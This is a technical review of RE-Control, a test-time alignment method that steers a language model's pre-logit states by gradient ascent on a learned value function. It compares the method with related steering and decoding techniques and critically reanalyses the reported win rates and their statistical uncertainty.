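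In *Evolutionary Guided Decoding*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared value functions on summaries of Reddit posts. They used each one to choose between candidate blocks of text and measured the average reward, which was 3.2 for the base model. A value function trained directly on the final reward reached 4.05, and one trained on a blend of the two targets, a technique called TD(λ), reached 4.15. Their own version used the direct target but sampled four answers per prompt, and it reached 4.25 before any further refinement. In a separate test on dialogue, results improved consistently up to four answers per prompt, and a fifth added little. So the number of answers per prompt may matter at least as much as the choice of target, and RE-Control uses only one.

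### One round of policy iteration

RE-Control learns a value function that predicts the expected reward if the base model finishes the answer without steering. At test time, however, steering continues until the end of the answer.

The standard way to deal with this mismatch in control theory is policy iteration. It computes the value function of an initial policy, then improves the policy by choosing, at each state, the input that leads to the highest expected value at the next step. The improved policy has its own value function, so the procedure repeats both steps until nothing changes. Kong and colleagues start with the policy of never adding a control input, $u_t = 0$, and do only one round. They say they stop there to avoid moving far from the base model.

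Even a single round comes with a guarantee. Write $V$ for the base model's value function and $\mathbb{E}_u$ for an average over texts that the steered model writes. Suppose that at every state the control input makes the expected value of the next state at least as high as the value of the current one, with the reward standing in for the value once the answer has ended. Applying this at each token in turn gives

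$$V(s_t) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_u[V(s_{t+1})] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_u[V(s_{t+2})] \;\le\; \dots \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_u[R]$$

The left end is the expected reward if the base model continues from here without steering, and the right end is the expected reward with steering. Steering with the base model's value function therefore cannot lower the expected reward, even though that function is calculated as if steering were about to stop, when it actually continues.

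Despite this guarantee, the result may not be the best possible. Suppose the first token is A or B, each with probability 0.5. After B, the reward is always 5. After A, the base model earns 10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, so A has a value of 1. The base model's expected reward is therefore 3. Suppose also that the controller can make either first token almost certain and, after A, can raise the probability of earning 10 to 0.9. Using the base model's values, the controller steers toward B and earns 5. In a second round, the value of A would account for steering after A and rise to 9, so the controller would choose A.

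The inequality also needs a value function that is exact on the full state, including states that steering creates. An exact function would be enough for edits to $o_t$. The next state depends only on the cache and the token that the model outputs, so the value of the cache together with the edited vector $o_t + u_t$ equals the expected value of the next state under the edited token probabilities, and raising one raises the other. But the network $V_\phi$ was trained only on vectors $o_t$ that the base model produced. Its predictions may be reasonable close to those vectors, and further away it extrapolates. Steering toward higher predictions also tends to lead to states whose value the network overestimates. The proof doesn't cover these errors because it applies to the exact function $V$, while the controller uses $V_\phi$.

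A second difference between training and use grows as the answer gets longer. Steering makes some texts more common than they were in the training data. The base model could have written any of these texts, so their true values are well defined, but the network may have been trained on few similar examples. Liu and colleagues call this the distributional gap and explain it in terms of coverage. A controller can approach the optimum only if the training data include the states that an optimal controller would visit, and the base model's answers may rarely reach those states.

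As a remedy, the researchers generate new answers guided by the value function after the first round, score them, and train again. In multi-turn dialogue, the average reward was 2.82 after one round, about 3.1 after two and 3.15 after three. On summaries, the second round added only 0.05. These rewards come from the same kind of reward model that supplied the training targets, so part of the gain could be overoptimisation. GPT-4 preferred the two-round version to the base model 77.5% of the time, but the researchers report no such figure for the one-round version, so this comparison doesn't show how much the second round contributed.

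Liu and colleagues choose between tokens or blocks of text and never edit a hidden state. For RE-Control, an equivalent second round would generate answers with the control input switched on and train the value function on them. This would help with unfamiliar texts, and could also help with edited vectors if the data included them. Kong and colleagues mention further rounds as a possible extension. Because their value function was not trained on edited states, a second round may help their method more than one that leaves the states alone.

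Good coverage also requires training data that includes bad answers. Liu and colleagues trained one value function on answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and another on answers from an uncensored version of the model, whose safety training had been undone. They then used each value function to steer the safety-trained model on a set of jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into giving harmful answers. The share of safe answers rose from 92.9% to 96.1% with the first value function and to 97.5% with the second. When they steered the uncensored model instead, the share rose from 65.3% to 81.0% with the first and to 86.2% with the second. Liu and colleagues suggest that the uncensored model's more varied answers made better training data, though they did not test this explanation. It is plausible, because a value function trained only on refusals would have little basis for scoring answers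 that comply with harmful requests.

### The network and what it reads

The network is a multilayer perceptron, a stack of linear maps with a simple nonlinear function between them. It has three layers for Vicuna-7B on HH-RLHF and two in the other three experiments (Falcon-7B on HH-RLHF, and Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B on SHP). The hidden layers are always 4,096 numbers wide. *Pref-CTRL* (2026), which describes a later method with the same network, gives the layout of the three-layer version. The first two layers each produce 4,096 numbers and replace the negative ones with zero, and the third reduces the result to a single prediction. This version has about 34 million weights, roughly half a percent of the number in the base model.

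Kong and colleagues train for 100 passes through the data with the Adam optimiser, a batch size of 512 and a learning rate of $10^{-4}$. *Pref-CTRL* uses a learning rate ten times lower and adds losses based on preference pairs. A network with 34 million weights, trained 100 times on each of 160,000 rewards, could memorise many of them. It is hard to tell whether it did, because Kong and colleagues do not report how accurately it predicts the reward of new answers. They use their validation prompts to choose the step size and number of updates instead.

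Because the network reads hidden states, it works only with the model that produced them. Another model's pre-logit state may have a different length, and even if the lengths match, its coordinates mean something different. Value functions that read text are easier to reuse. Mudgal and colleagues moved theirs to larger base models without retraining and still matched best-of-N, and Liu and colleagues used one trained on a 3-billion-parameter model's answers to guide models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. But a value function that reads text must itself be a language model, while RE-Control's needs only a few layers because the base model has already done most of the processing.

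The Bellman equation holds for the cache $h_t$ and the pre-logit state $o_t$ together, but this network receives only $o_t$. In the published paper, Kong and colleagues acknowledge that policy iteration strictly requires the full state as input, a remark missing from their June 2024 preprint. They add that the control input can still be confined to part of the state, so one could train on both $h_t$ and $o_t$, then adjust only $o_t$ at test time. They use $o_t$ alone because, they say, it already performs well.

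The problem is that $o_t$ is used to predict the next token, and two answers can have the same next word but very different rewards. If their pre-logit states were identical and their rewards were 2 and 8, the network could do no better than predict the average, 5, for both.

Bootstrapping makes this worse. Suppose that half the answers are good, with a reward of 8, and half are bad, with a reward of 2. Near the end, the pre-logit state $o_t$ still differs between good and bad answers. At the last step, the model is about to produce the end token in either case, and suppose that the two states look the same. The network learns a value of 5 for this last state, then uses 5 as the target for the state before it in both good and bad answers. It therefore learns the same value for both, even where $o_t$ differs. Regression on the final reward would have learned 8 and 2 for those earlier states.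 With the Bellman loss, the reward enters training only through the last state of an answer, where good and bad answers have the same next token.

Real pre-logit states have thousands of dimensions, and two of them are unlikely to be identical. In their tests, Mishra and colleagues used an algorithm that recovers prompts from ordinary activations, so hidden states evidently retain a lot of information about the text behind them. The tests don't establish how much of that information a two-layer network can extract. The partial state also affects the gradient, as the next section explains.

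Kong and colleagues do sketch a way to include the cache. The difficulty is that the cache grows with the text, while a multilayer perceptron needs an input of fixed size. Their solution borrows from attention. They would introduce a vector $q$, compare it with each stored key $k_j$ by a dot product, and use the results to weight the stored values, here written $z_j$. With the usual softmax weights this gives

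$$c_t = \sum_j a_j\, z_j, \qquad a_j = \frac{e^{\,q \cdot k_j}}{\sum_l e^{\,q \cdot k_l}}$$

If three earlier tokens have dot products of 2, 0 and 0, their weights are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. The summary $c_t$ has the same length however many tokens there are, and the network would take it as input along with $o_t$. Training would presumably adjust $q$ to give more weight to the parts of the text that matter for the reward, such as an earlier promise to give dangerous instructions.

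Kong and colleagues' sketch does not specify which layers' keys and values to read, or whether each layer would get its own $q$. A single weighted average also discards much of what the cache contains. Kong and colleagues did not train such a network, so their experiments do not measure how much accuracy the value function loses without the cache.

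## Finding the control input by gradient ascent

RE-Control uses the trained value network to search for a pre-logit state close to the current one but with a higher predicted value. The search follows the gradient $\nabla V_\phi(o)$, a vector the same size as $o$ that points in the direction where the predicted value rises fastest.

### The update for one token

The transformer computes $o_t$ as usual. RE-Control then sets $u = 0$ and repeats the following step $n$ times, with step size $\alpha$:

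$$u \leftarrow u + \alpha\, \nabla V_\phi(o_t + u)$$

The final $u$ is the control input $u_t$. The program samples the next token from the probabilities that $o_t + u_t$ produces, then restarts the search from $u = 0$ at the next state, $o_{t+1}$. Only the small value network runs inside the loop. Its weights stay fixed because the loop computes the gradient with respect to the network's input, not its weights as in training.

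Kong and colleagues used these settings:

| Dataset | Base model | $\alpha$ | $n$ | $\alpha n$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Vicuna-7B | 0.5 | 30 | 15 |
| HH-RLHF | Falcon-7B | 0.2 | 200 | 40 |
| SHP | Vicuna-7B | 1.0 | 50 | 50 |
| SHP | Llama3-8B | 1.0 | 30 | 30 |

An answer of 128 tokens therefore takes 3,840 gradient steps with Vicuna-7B on HH-RLHF and 25,600 with Falcon-7B.

They chose the settings with the highest sum of average reward, diversity (how little the text repeats itself) and coherence (how closely it relates to the prompt) on 1,000 prompts held out from the training data. Diversity and coherence cannot exceed 1, but the reward has no such limit, so a setting that raises the reward by one point scores higher even if coherence falls by half.

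### Small steps in place of a penalty

The objective in control form subtracts $\lambda\|u\|^2$ from the expected reward, but the update rule contains no such term. With the penalty included, each step would be

$$u \leftarrow u + \alpha\big(\nabla V_\phi(o_t + u) - 2\lambda u\big)$$

and the second part would pull $u$ back toward zero more strongly the further it had moved. Kong and colleagues leave it out and rely on a small step size and a limited number of steps, which they call implicit regularisation.

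This does limit the size of the input. Each step has length $\alpha\|\nabla V_\phi\|$, and the total displacement cannot exceed the sum of the steps, so

$$\|u_t\| \le \alpha\, n\, G$$

where $G$ is the length of the largest gradient met along the way. The two sides are equal if every gradient has the same direction and length. The last column of the table gives $\alpha n$, but it doesn't show which model received the largest push, because $G$ depends on the value network and on the scale of the reward. If someone multiplied all the rewards by ten, an accurate value network would have gradients ten times as long, and the same $\alpha$ and $n$ would push the state much further. Settings tuned for one reward model may therefore be useless for another.

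If the value function has the same slope $g$ everywhere, a few small gradient steps can have exactly the same effect as the penalty. The penalised objective is highest at $u = g/(2\lambda)$, and $n$ steps with step size $\alpha$ lead to $u = \alpha n g$. These are equal when $\lambda = 1/(2\alpha n)$, which is about 0.033 for Vicuna-7B on HH-RLHF and 0.0125 for Falcon-7B.

Now suppose that the value function curves downward. Along one direction, let the value at distance $v$ be $gv - cv^2/2$, which peaks at $g/c$. After $n$ steps the search has reached

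$$v = \frac{g}{c}\big(1 - (1-\alpha c)^n\big)$$

and the penalised optimum is $g/(c + 2\lambda)$. Take $g = 1$ and the Vicuna settings on HH-RLHF. With strong curvature, $c = 1$, the steps reach 1.00 and the penalised optimum is 0.94. With weak curvature, $c = 0.01$, the values are 13.96 and 13.04. So the substitute is quite good as long as the steps are small compared with the curvature. If $\alpha c$ exceeds 2, each step overshoots the peak by more than the last one and the search diverges. Kong and colleagues observed that the reward falls when the step size is too large, and they give inaccurate control inputs as the reason. Too many steps can also ruin the text, even when each is small.

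Limiting the length of $u_t$ also loosely limits how far the token probabilities can move. Entesari and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between the steered and unsteered distributions of one token is at most $\tfrac12\sigma^2\|u_t\|^2$, where $\sigma$ is the largest factor by which the head can stretch a vector. Combined with the limit above, this means the divergence is at most $\tfrac12(\sigma\alpha n G)^2$ per token.

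### Linear value functions and static vectors

If the value function is linear, $V(o) = a \cdot o + b$, its gradient is $a$ at every state. With $n$ gradient steps of size $\alpha$, RE-Control would then add $\alpha n a$ at every token of every answer. This is a static steering vector, and finding it requires no search.

The static baseline in the RE-Control experiments adds the weight vector of a linear regression to the pre-logit state, with a strength between 1.5 and 2.5, depending on the model. RE-Control did better, and Kong and colleagues attribute this to its input adjusting during the answer. However, the two methods also learn from different data. The regression is trained only on the state after the prompt, before the answer begins, while RE-Control's network is trained on states throughout the answer. The regression can therefore learn which prompts tend to earn high rewards, but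 not what separates a good answer from a bad one. A fairer test of whether adjusting the input helps would compare RE-Control with a linear value function trained on the same states and with the same loss.

The network's push can vary because the network is nonlinear. A two-layer network that replaces negative numbers with zero computes

$$V(o) = \sum_j v_j \max(0,\; r_j \cdot o + b_j) + b$$

where each term in the sum is a hidden unit. A unit with a positive value inside the brackets contributes the fixed vector $v_j r_j$ to the gradient, and every other unit contributes nothing. In effect, the network stores up to 4,096 static steering vectors, and the current state determines which of them to add together. With just two units, for example, let $V(o) = 2\max(0, o_2) - \max(0, o_1)$. The gradient is (−1, 2) at the state (1, 1), (−1, 0) at (1, −1) and (0, 2) at (−1, 1).

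While the same units stay active, the value function is exactly linear and every step of the search is identical. The direction changes only when the state crosses a boundary where a unit switches on or off. Many such boundaries together can approximate a smooth curve with a peak, but between boundaries the steps don't shrink, so only the limit on the number of steps bounds the search.

Varying the direction is not the only way to adapt to the context. Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024), in *LiSeCo*, keep the direction fixed and vary the length. They train a linear probe at each layer of a model to score a property such as toxicity, then compute the shortest edit that brings the score into a permitted range. If the probe's score at state $x$ is $a \cdot x$ and the upper limit is $m$, the edit is

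$$\theta = \frac{m - a \cdot x}{\|a\|^2}\, a \quad \text{if } a \cdot x > m, \qquad \theta = 0 \ \text{ if the score is already in range}$$

and the formula for a score below the lower limit has the same form. With $a = (3, 4)$, a score of 10 and a limit of 5, the edit is −0.2 times $a$, or (−0.6, −0.8), which lowers the score by exactly 5. There is no gradient to compute and no step size to tune.

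The edit depends on the state here because the goal is to bring the score into a target range. Cheng and Amo Alonso also consider pushing the score as far as possible within a limit on the length of the edit, where the best edit is one fixed vector. RE-Control's objective is closer to this second goal, since a higher reward is always better, so a linear value function would reduce its edit to a fixed vector. With a linear value function and a target reward, one could instead use the closed-form edit and leave answers that are already going well unchanged.

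The formula guarantees the probe's score but not the toxicity or sentiment of the text. In tests on Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B, the probe scores landed in the requested range. The share of toxic or negative text fell as the researchers lowered the requested score, but it did not reach zero even at the most extreme setting. Cheng and Amo Alonso prove that control of the score carries over to the text if the probe correctly predicts the final text's score from every point in activation space. They acknowledge that this condition rarely holds in practice. RE-Control similarly relies on its value network making accurate predictions, at least near the states it edits.

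### The gradient that would raise the expected reward

A network can predict rewards well and still have a misleading gradient. The gradient that RE-Control needs can be derived from the equations for the steered model. The derivation below is not a published finding.

Let $Q(y)$ be the value of the state after the model outputs token $y$, or the reward itself if $y$ is the end token. An edit to the pre-logit state does not enter the cache, so $Q(y)$ does not depend on $u$. The edit changes only the probabilities, and the expected value is

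$$J(u) = \sum_y p_u(y)\, Q(y), \qquad p_u = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W(o_t + u)\big)$$

Write $w_y$ for the row of the head that belongs to token $y$. Differentiating the softmax gives

$$\nabla p_u(y) = p_u(y)\Big(w_y - \sum_z p_u(z)\, w_z\Big)$$

Substituting this into $J$ and collecting terms leads to

$$\nabla J(u) = \sum_y p_u(y)\,\big(Q(y) - \bar Q\big)\, w_y, \qquad \bar Q = \sum_y p_u(y)\, Q(y)$$

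The gradient moves the state toward the rows of better-than-average tokens and away from the rows of worse ones. Each token counts in proportion to its probability, so an excellent token that the model almost never outputs has little influence. If all tokens lead to equally good answers, the gradient is zero and steering at this step gains nothing.

In the toy model with three tokens, the rows are A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (−1, −1), the state is (1, 0), and the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Let B lead to a reward of 1 and the others to 0, so that $Q = (0, 1, 0)$ and $\bar Q = 0.245$. The three terms are

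$$0.665 \cdot (-0.245)\,(1, 0) \;+\; 0.245 \cdot 0.755\,(0, 1) \;+\; 0.090 \cdot (-0.245)\,(-1, -1)$$

and they add up to about (−0.141, 0.207). One step with $\alpha = 1$ moves the state to (0.859, 0.207) and raises the expected reward from 0.245 to about 0.31. Three steps, with the gradient recomputed each time, raise it to about 0.51. The first step produces a KL divergence of 0.012. The limit proved by Entesari and colleagues is 0.094 in this case, since $\sigma^2 = 3$ for this head, so the probabilities moved much less than the limit allows.

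Computing $Q$ for every token is too expensive in a real model, but a value function of the full state makes this unnecessary. By the Bellman equation,

$$V(h_t, o_t) = \sum_y \mathrm{softmax}(W o_t)_y \; Q_{h_t}(y)$$

where the subscript on $Q$ is a reminder that it depends on the cache. The pre-logit state appears only in the probabilities. Differentiating with respect to $o_t$, with the cache held fixed, therefore gives exactly $\nabla J$. An accurate value function of the full state would supply the right direction in a single backward pass through a small network. (The sampled answers that Entesari and colleagues use in place of a value function estimate the same gradient, averaged over the texts that can precede the token.)

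### What a network learns from the pre-logit state alone

Without the cache, RE-Control's network can at best predict the average value over all the contexts in which a given $o$ occurs. Let $q(y, o)$ be the average of $Q_h(y)$ over those contexts. The network's ideal output and its gradient are then

$$\bar V(o) = \sum_y p_o(y)\, q(y, o)$$

$$\nabla \bar V(o) = \sum_y \nabla p_o(y)\; q(y,o) \;+\; \sum_y p_o(y)\, \nabla_o\, q(y, o)$$

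The first sum is the correct gradient, averaged over the contexts that share this pre-logit state. The second arises because different pre-logit states tend to occur in different contexts. Steering changes the state but not the context, so any improvement the second sum predicts will not happen.

We can see this in the toy model by adding a third coordinate to the state that the head ignores, so that the head's rows become (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (−1, −1, 0). Suppose that this coordinate is 1 in polite conversations and 0 in rude ones, and that answers in polite conversations earn 2 points more. A network trained on such data learns a slope of 2 along the third coordinate. At the state (1, 0, 0), the gradient is (−0.141, 0.207, 2). One step with $\alpha = 1$ raises the predicted reward from 0.245 to about 4.31, but the true expected reward rises only to 0.31, as before. The move along the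 third coordinate adds 4 points of predicted reward but does not change the probability of any token or make the conversation less rude.

This part of the push does no harm by itself, but it raises the edit's squared length from 0.06 to 4.06. The penalty in the control objective would therefore be about 65 times as high for the same change in the text. A real head with 32,000 rows is probably completely insensitive to few directions, if any, but it may respond weakly to many.

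The second sum can also point the wrong way along directions that do matter. Suppose half the prompts are requests for help with a crime. For these, the model outputs "illegal" with probability 0.6, which earns a reward of 4, and every other token earns 0, so the average reward is 2.4. The other prompts are harmless. For them, "illegal" has probability 0.1 and the reward is always 8. If a network's only input is the probability of "illegal" and it fits a straight line through the two averages, it predicts a higher reward when that probability is lower. Lowering the probability from 0.6 to 0.5 on a criminal request then raises the predicted reward by 1.12 but reduces the true average reward by 0.4.

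Real pre-logit states contain far more information than this, and a network that can distinguish the two kinds of prompt may learn the right slope for each. Steering raised the average reward in Kong and colleagues' experiments, so their network's slope must be at least partly right. One could measure how accurate the slope is by sampling continuations after the most likely tokens at a few hundred positions, computing $\nabla J$ from the rewards, and comparing its direction with that of $\nabla V_\phi$.

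A result from Cheng and Amo Alonso suggests that the problem occurs in practice. They used their probes to steer English text into Spanish, and an automatic classifier estimated the probability that the output was Spanish. The average was between 0.92 and 0.99 for the three models when they edited every layer from the eighth onward, but between 0.40 and 0.45 when they edited only the last layer, as RE-Control does. A direction that indicates which language the text has been in may do little to make the next token Spanish. Another possible explanation is that an edit at the last layer is a single change that never enters the cache. Editing one middle layer worked better than editing the last layer for Llama (0.78) and Mistral (0.57), but made almost no difference for Gemma (0.46).

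### Gradients through the cache

PPLM edited the cache by gradient more than four years before RE-Control. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, write $H_t$ for the cache and $\Delta H_t$ for the edit, which starts at zero. For a desired attribute $a$, such as a topic or a positive tone, they repeat the following update three to ten times per token:

$$\Delta H_t \leftarrow \Delta H_t + \alpha\, \frac{\nabla \log p(a \mid H_t + \Delta H_t)}{\|\nabla \log p(a \mid H_t + \Delta H_t)\|^{\gamma}}$$

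PPLM then runs the transformer again on the latest token with the edited cache and samples the next token from the resulting distribution, so the edit affects that token as well as later ones. Each update requires a backward pass through the transformer, whereas RE-Control needs one only through its value network.

When $\gamma = 1$, dividing by the length of the gradient also gives every step length $\alpha$ within each layer, since PPLM normalises the layers separately. So $n$ steps move each layer's cache by at most $\alpha n$, however steep the score is. RE-Control doesn't normalise the gradient, which is why $G$ appears in its limit. If it did, the useless third coordinate in the toy model would become harmful, because it would account for nearly the whole length of the step, and the component in the directions that change the text would be only about an eighth of that length.

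The simplest score in PPLM uses a list of words on a topic, and $\log p(a)$ is the logarithm of the total probability that the next token is on the list. If B is the only word on the list, the gradient with respect to the pre-logit state is (−0.141, 0.207) divided by 0.245, which points in the same direction as the exact gradient above. A word list is therefore equivalent to a reward of 1 if the next token is on the list. It ignores the rest of the answer, but its advantage over a value network is that it depends only on the token probabilities, so no edit can raise the score without changing them.

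For attributes that are hard to capture with a list, Dathathri and colleagues train a single-layer classifier on the average of the pre-logit states. To make the gradient account for the next token, which the model has not yet sampled, they feed the transformer a probability-weighted average of all the token embeddings and apply the classifier to the result. This gives a biased estimate because a transformer's response to an average of embeddings is not the average of its responses to the separate tokens. Squaring behaves the same way. The average of −1 and 1 is 0, whose square is 0, but the average of their squares is 1. RE-Control avoids this bias because its value network learns the average over possible next tokens during training.

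Dathathri and colleagues warn that the text quickly becomes unrealistic if the edits are unconstrained, so they add two safeguards that RE-Control lacks. The first is an explicit KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01. The second mixes the steered distribution $\tilde p$ with the original $p$ by sampling in proportion to $\tilde p^{\,g}\, p^{\,1-g}$, with $g$ between 0.8 and 0.95. For an edit to the pre-logit state, this mixing would be exactly equivalent to using the shorter input $g u$, because the scores are linear in $u$. The equivalence does not hold for an edit to the cache, which passes through many nonlinear layers before it reaches the scores.

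In human evaluations with a 345-million-parameter version of GPT-2, editing the cache with word lists raised the share of on-topic passages from 11.1% to 46.9%. The average fluency rating fell from 3.60 to 3.39 out of 5. Sampling several unedited passages and keeping the one with the highest score raised the share to only 15.8%, probably because the base model rarely wrote about the topic.

For sentiment, by contrast, gradient editing raised the share of passages with the intended sentiment from 19.3% to 39.6%, but fluency dropped from 3.54 to 2.79. Choosing among unedited samples did about as well, reaching 41.5% without lowering fluency, which was 3.65. Combining the two methods reached 73.7%, with a fluency of 3.29.

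## Effects on answer quality in the original experiments

Kong and colleagues tested RE-Control in 2024 on four combinations of model and dataset. Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B answered prompts from HH-RLHF, and Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B answered Reddit questions from SHP. All three models could already follow instructions, so the experiments measure what steering adds to a working assistant. Unless stated otherwise, the figures below come from the paper's NeurIPS version.

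### Four measures of quality

Diversity measures how little an answer repeats itself. For runs of two, three and four words, it divides the number of distinct runs by the total number, then multiplies the three fractions:

$$\text{diversity}(y) = \prod_{n=2}^{4} \frac{\text{distinct runs of } n \text{ words in } y}{\text{all runs of } n \text{ words in } y}$$

The sentence "I like tea and I like cake" has six pairs of neighbouring words, five of them distinct, and repeats no sequence of three or more words. It therefore scores 5/6, or 0.83. Vicuna's unsteered answers on HH-RLHF average 0.816.

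Coherence measures how closely an answer relates to its prompt. A separate model, SimCSE, turns the prompt and the answer into vectors that represent their meanings, and coherence is the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. A better answer can have a lower score. On SHP, a short instruction in the prompt reduced Vicuna's coherence from 0.657 to 0.570, while its win rate rose from 40.3% to 56.6%.

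The average reward is the mean score that the answers receive from the reward model, which also supplied the value function's training targets.

To measure the win rate, GPT-4 compares each of the model's answers with the one that the dataset marks as preferred. It sees the two in random order and scores each from 1 to 10, and the model's answer wins if its score is higher. In SHP, the preferred answer is a Reddit comment. Kong and colleagues do not say how they count equal scores. If a tie is not a win, a model whose answers are exactly as good as the preferred ones would have a win rate below 50%.

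GPT-4 was instructed to consider helpfulness, harmlessness, level of detail and several other qualities, then give one overall score, so we can't tell from the win rate whether steering made answers more useful or only safer. Kong and colleagues report no human ratings, but they cite earlier work in which GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time. Random mistakes by GPT-4 would tend to shrink the gaps between methods, but a consistent preference for longer answers could create a gap between equally good ones. The paper does not report answer lengths.

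### The win rates

The first table shows the percentage of answers that GPT-4 scored higher than the dataset's preferred answer. "Prompting" means adding a short text that describes the assistant as giving helpful, detailed and polite answers.

| Method | Vicuna, HH-RLHF | Falcon, HH-RLHF | Vicuna, SHP | Llama3, SHP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 57.6 | 42.3 | 40.3 | 56.3 |
| Static vector | 64.3 | 52.6 | 49.3 | 57.0 |
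| Controlled decoding, prefix scorer | 74.6 | 49.6 | 41.0 | 64.0 |
| RE-Control | 75.6 | 58.0 | 58.0 | 71.0 |
| Prompting | 66.0 | 52.3 | 56.6 | 59.6 |
| Controlled decoding + prompting | 74.3 | 51.6 | 56.3 | 68.0 |
| RE-Control + prompting | 80.3 | 62.6 | 63.6 | 77.0 |

Without prompting, RE-Control's win rate was 14.7 to 18 points higher than the base model's. Average diversity and coherence changed by no more than 0.011, so there is no sign that the edits damaged the text at the chosen settings. Adding RE-Control to a prompted model raised the win rate by 7 to 17.4 points.

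For Vicuna on SHP, adding a couple of sentences to the prompt did about as well as RE-Control's value function, which was trained on millions of states. Prompting alone reached 56.6%, compared with 58% for RE-Control.

In one printed example, a user asks Vicuna for the easiest way to lie their way to the top of an organisation. The steered and unsteered answers begin with the same sixteen words. The unsteered answer continues with a caveat that it depends on the company and a list of tactics such as exaggerating one's skills. The steered answer turns to the honesty that people expect of leaders and recommends good work instead. Kong and colleagues picked this example as an illustration, so it isn't evidence of how often steering changes answers in this way.

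### How much could be chance

GPT-4 judged answers to 300 randomly chosen HH-RLHF prompts. If a method's true win rate is $p$, the standard error of the measured rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{300}}$$

or about 2.5 points for a win rate of 75%. When we compare two such methods, both measurements contain error, and the standard error of the difference is about 3.5 points. Kong and colleagues give the number of judged prompts only for HH-RLHF. But every SHP win rate also matches a whole number of wins out of 300, cut to one decimal, so the same calculation should apply.

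For Vicuna on HH-RLHF, RE-Control's 75.6% corresponds to 227 wins, and controlled decoding's 74.6% to 224. A difference of three wins is no evidence that either method is better, because two equally good methods would differ by three or more wins more than 75% of the time.

The next table gives RE-Control's lead in percentage points. The standard error of each figure is between 3.4 and 4.1 points.

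| Comparison | Vicuna, HH-RLHF | Falcon, HH-RLHF | Vicuna, SHP | Llama3, SHP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Control over static vector | 11.3 | 5.4 | 8.7 | 14.0 |
| RE-Control over controlled decoding | 1.0 | 8.4 | 17.0 | 7.0 |
| RE-Control + prompting over the strongest baseline | 5.7 | 10.0 | 7.0 | 9.0 |

Several of these leads are smaller than two standard errors, including the 5.4-point lead over the static vector on Falcon. Together they are more convincing, because all twelve are in the same direction. The average lead over the static vector is 9.9 points, with a standard error of about 2, and the average in the bottom row is 7.9 points, with a standard error of about 1.9.

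These standard errors assume that the methods' results are independent. If all the methods answered the same 300 prompts, hard prompts would have lowered all the win rates together, and the leads would be more certain than these errors indicate. But the standard errors don't include variation from training. A value network trained from a different random start might steer better or worse, and the paper gives only one result for each setting.

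Kong and colleagues describe the leads in the bottom row as improvements of 7.6%, 19.0%, 12.4% and 13.2%. These are relative percentages. On Falcon, for example, 62.6 is 19% more than 52.6, a difference of ten wins per hundred prompts.

The Falcon comparison also favors RE-Control because it was prompted and the strongest baseline, the static vector, was not. The experiments did not test a static vector with prompting. Prompting alone raised Falcon's win rate by ten points, so a prompted static vector might have come close to RE-Control's 62.6%. Comparing the two methods without prompting is fairer, and there RE-Control led by 5.4 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

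### Unequal tuning of the baselines

The controlled-decoding baseline uses RE-Control's value function as its prefix scorer. This is a good design because it compares two ways of using the same predictions. Controlled decoding uses them to rank ten candidate tokens, while RE-Control follows their gradient.

Kong and colleagues tuned RE-Control but not controlled decoding. They used validation prompts to choose RE-Control's step size and number of updates, as well as the strength of the static vector. For controlled decoding, they kept an existing program's default settings of ten candidates and a weight of 1 on the reward. The best weight depends on the scale of the reward, as does the best step size.

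For Vicuna on SHP, controlled decoding's default weight seems to have been too low. The method raised the average reward by only 0.06 and the win rate by 0.7 points, so it hardly steered the model. RE-Control's 17-point lead in that setting may therefore be due more to the weight than to the method. ARGS, another form of controlled decoding, scores candidate tokens with the reward model itself. Its win rate in the same setting was 55.6%, statistically indistinguishable from RE-Control's 58%. On HH-RLHF with Vicuna, it reached 72.3%. ARGS needs a reward model that uses the same tokenizer as the base model, so there are no results for Falcon or Llama3. It is also much slower, as the next section describes.

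Kong and colleagues observe that prompting helps RE-Control more than it helps controlled decoding, and suggest that this is because editing activations is more flexible than changing the final token probabilities. That can't explain the difference in these experiments, because RE-Control's edits to $o_t$ also act only through the token probabilities, and they can produce fewer distributions than reweighting every token separately could. Controlled decoding loses much of that flexibility by considering only ten candidates, so this limit could explain the difference, as could the untuned weight.

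The comparison omits best-of-N, which needs no value function and has done well against more elaborate methods elsewhere. A rough calculation suggests it could be a strong baseline here. If the rewards of repeated answers to one prompt are normally distributed with standard deviation $s$, keeping the better of two answers raises the average reward by $0.56s$. RE-Control raised Vicuna's average reward on HH-RLHF by 0.32, which two samples would match if $s$ were 0.57. More samples would match it with a smaller $s$. The paper doesn't report $s$.

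### Reward and win rate disagree

On Falcon, RE-Control had a lower average reward than both controlled decoding and prompting alone. Without prompting, the averages were 3.439 for the base model, 3.512 for RE-Control and 4.397 for controlled decoding. Prompting alone reached 4.010. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, RE-Control's gain of 0.07 over the base model corresponds to a 52% chance that a person would prefer the steered answer to the unsteered one, compared with 72% for controlled decoding's gain of 0.96.

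GPT-4 ranked the two methods in the opposite order, with 58% for RE-Control and 49.6% for controlled decoding. Controlled decoding also lowered diversity from 0.705 to 0.648 and coherence from 0.613 to 0.575. In an earlier version of the paper, Kong and colleagues suggested that controlled decoding may have overoptimised the reward. That is plausible, since overoptimisation would be expected to make text more repetitive and less relevant. The published version contains no comment on this result.

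Overoptimisation can explain why a high reward came with a modest win rate, but not how RE-Control's win rate on Falcon rose from 42.3% to 58% with hardly any increase in reward. On the Bradley–Terry scale, that rise against the same opponent takes a gain of about 0.63, nine times the gain the reward model measured.

Reward and win rate are also mismatched for the static vector. On HH-RLHF, it raised the average reward by about 0.01 for both Vicuna and Falcon, but raised their win rates by 6.7 and 10.3 points. For Llama3 on SHP, it raised the reward by 0.15 but the win rate by only 0.7 points. If these methods improve answers by raising the reward, larger gains in reward should come with larger gains in win rate.

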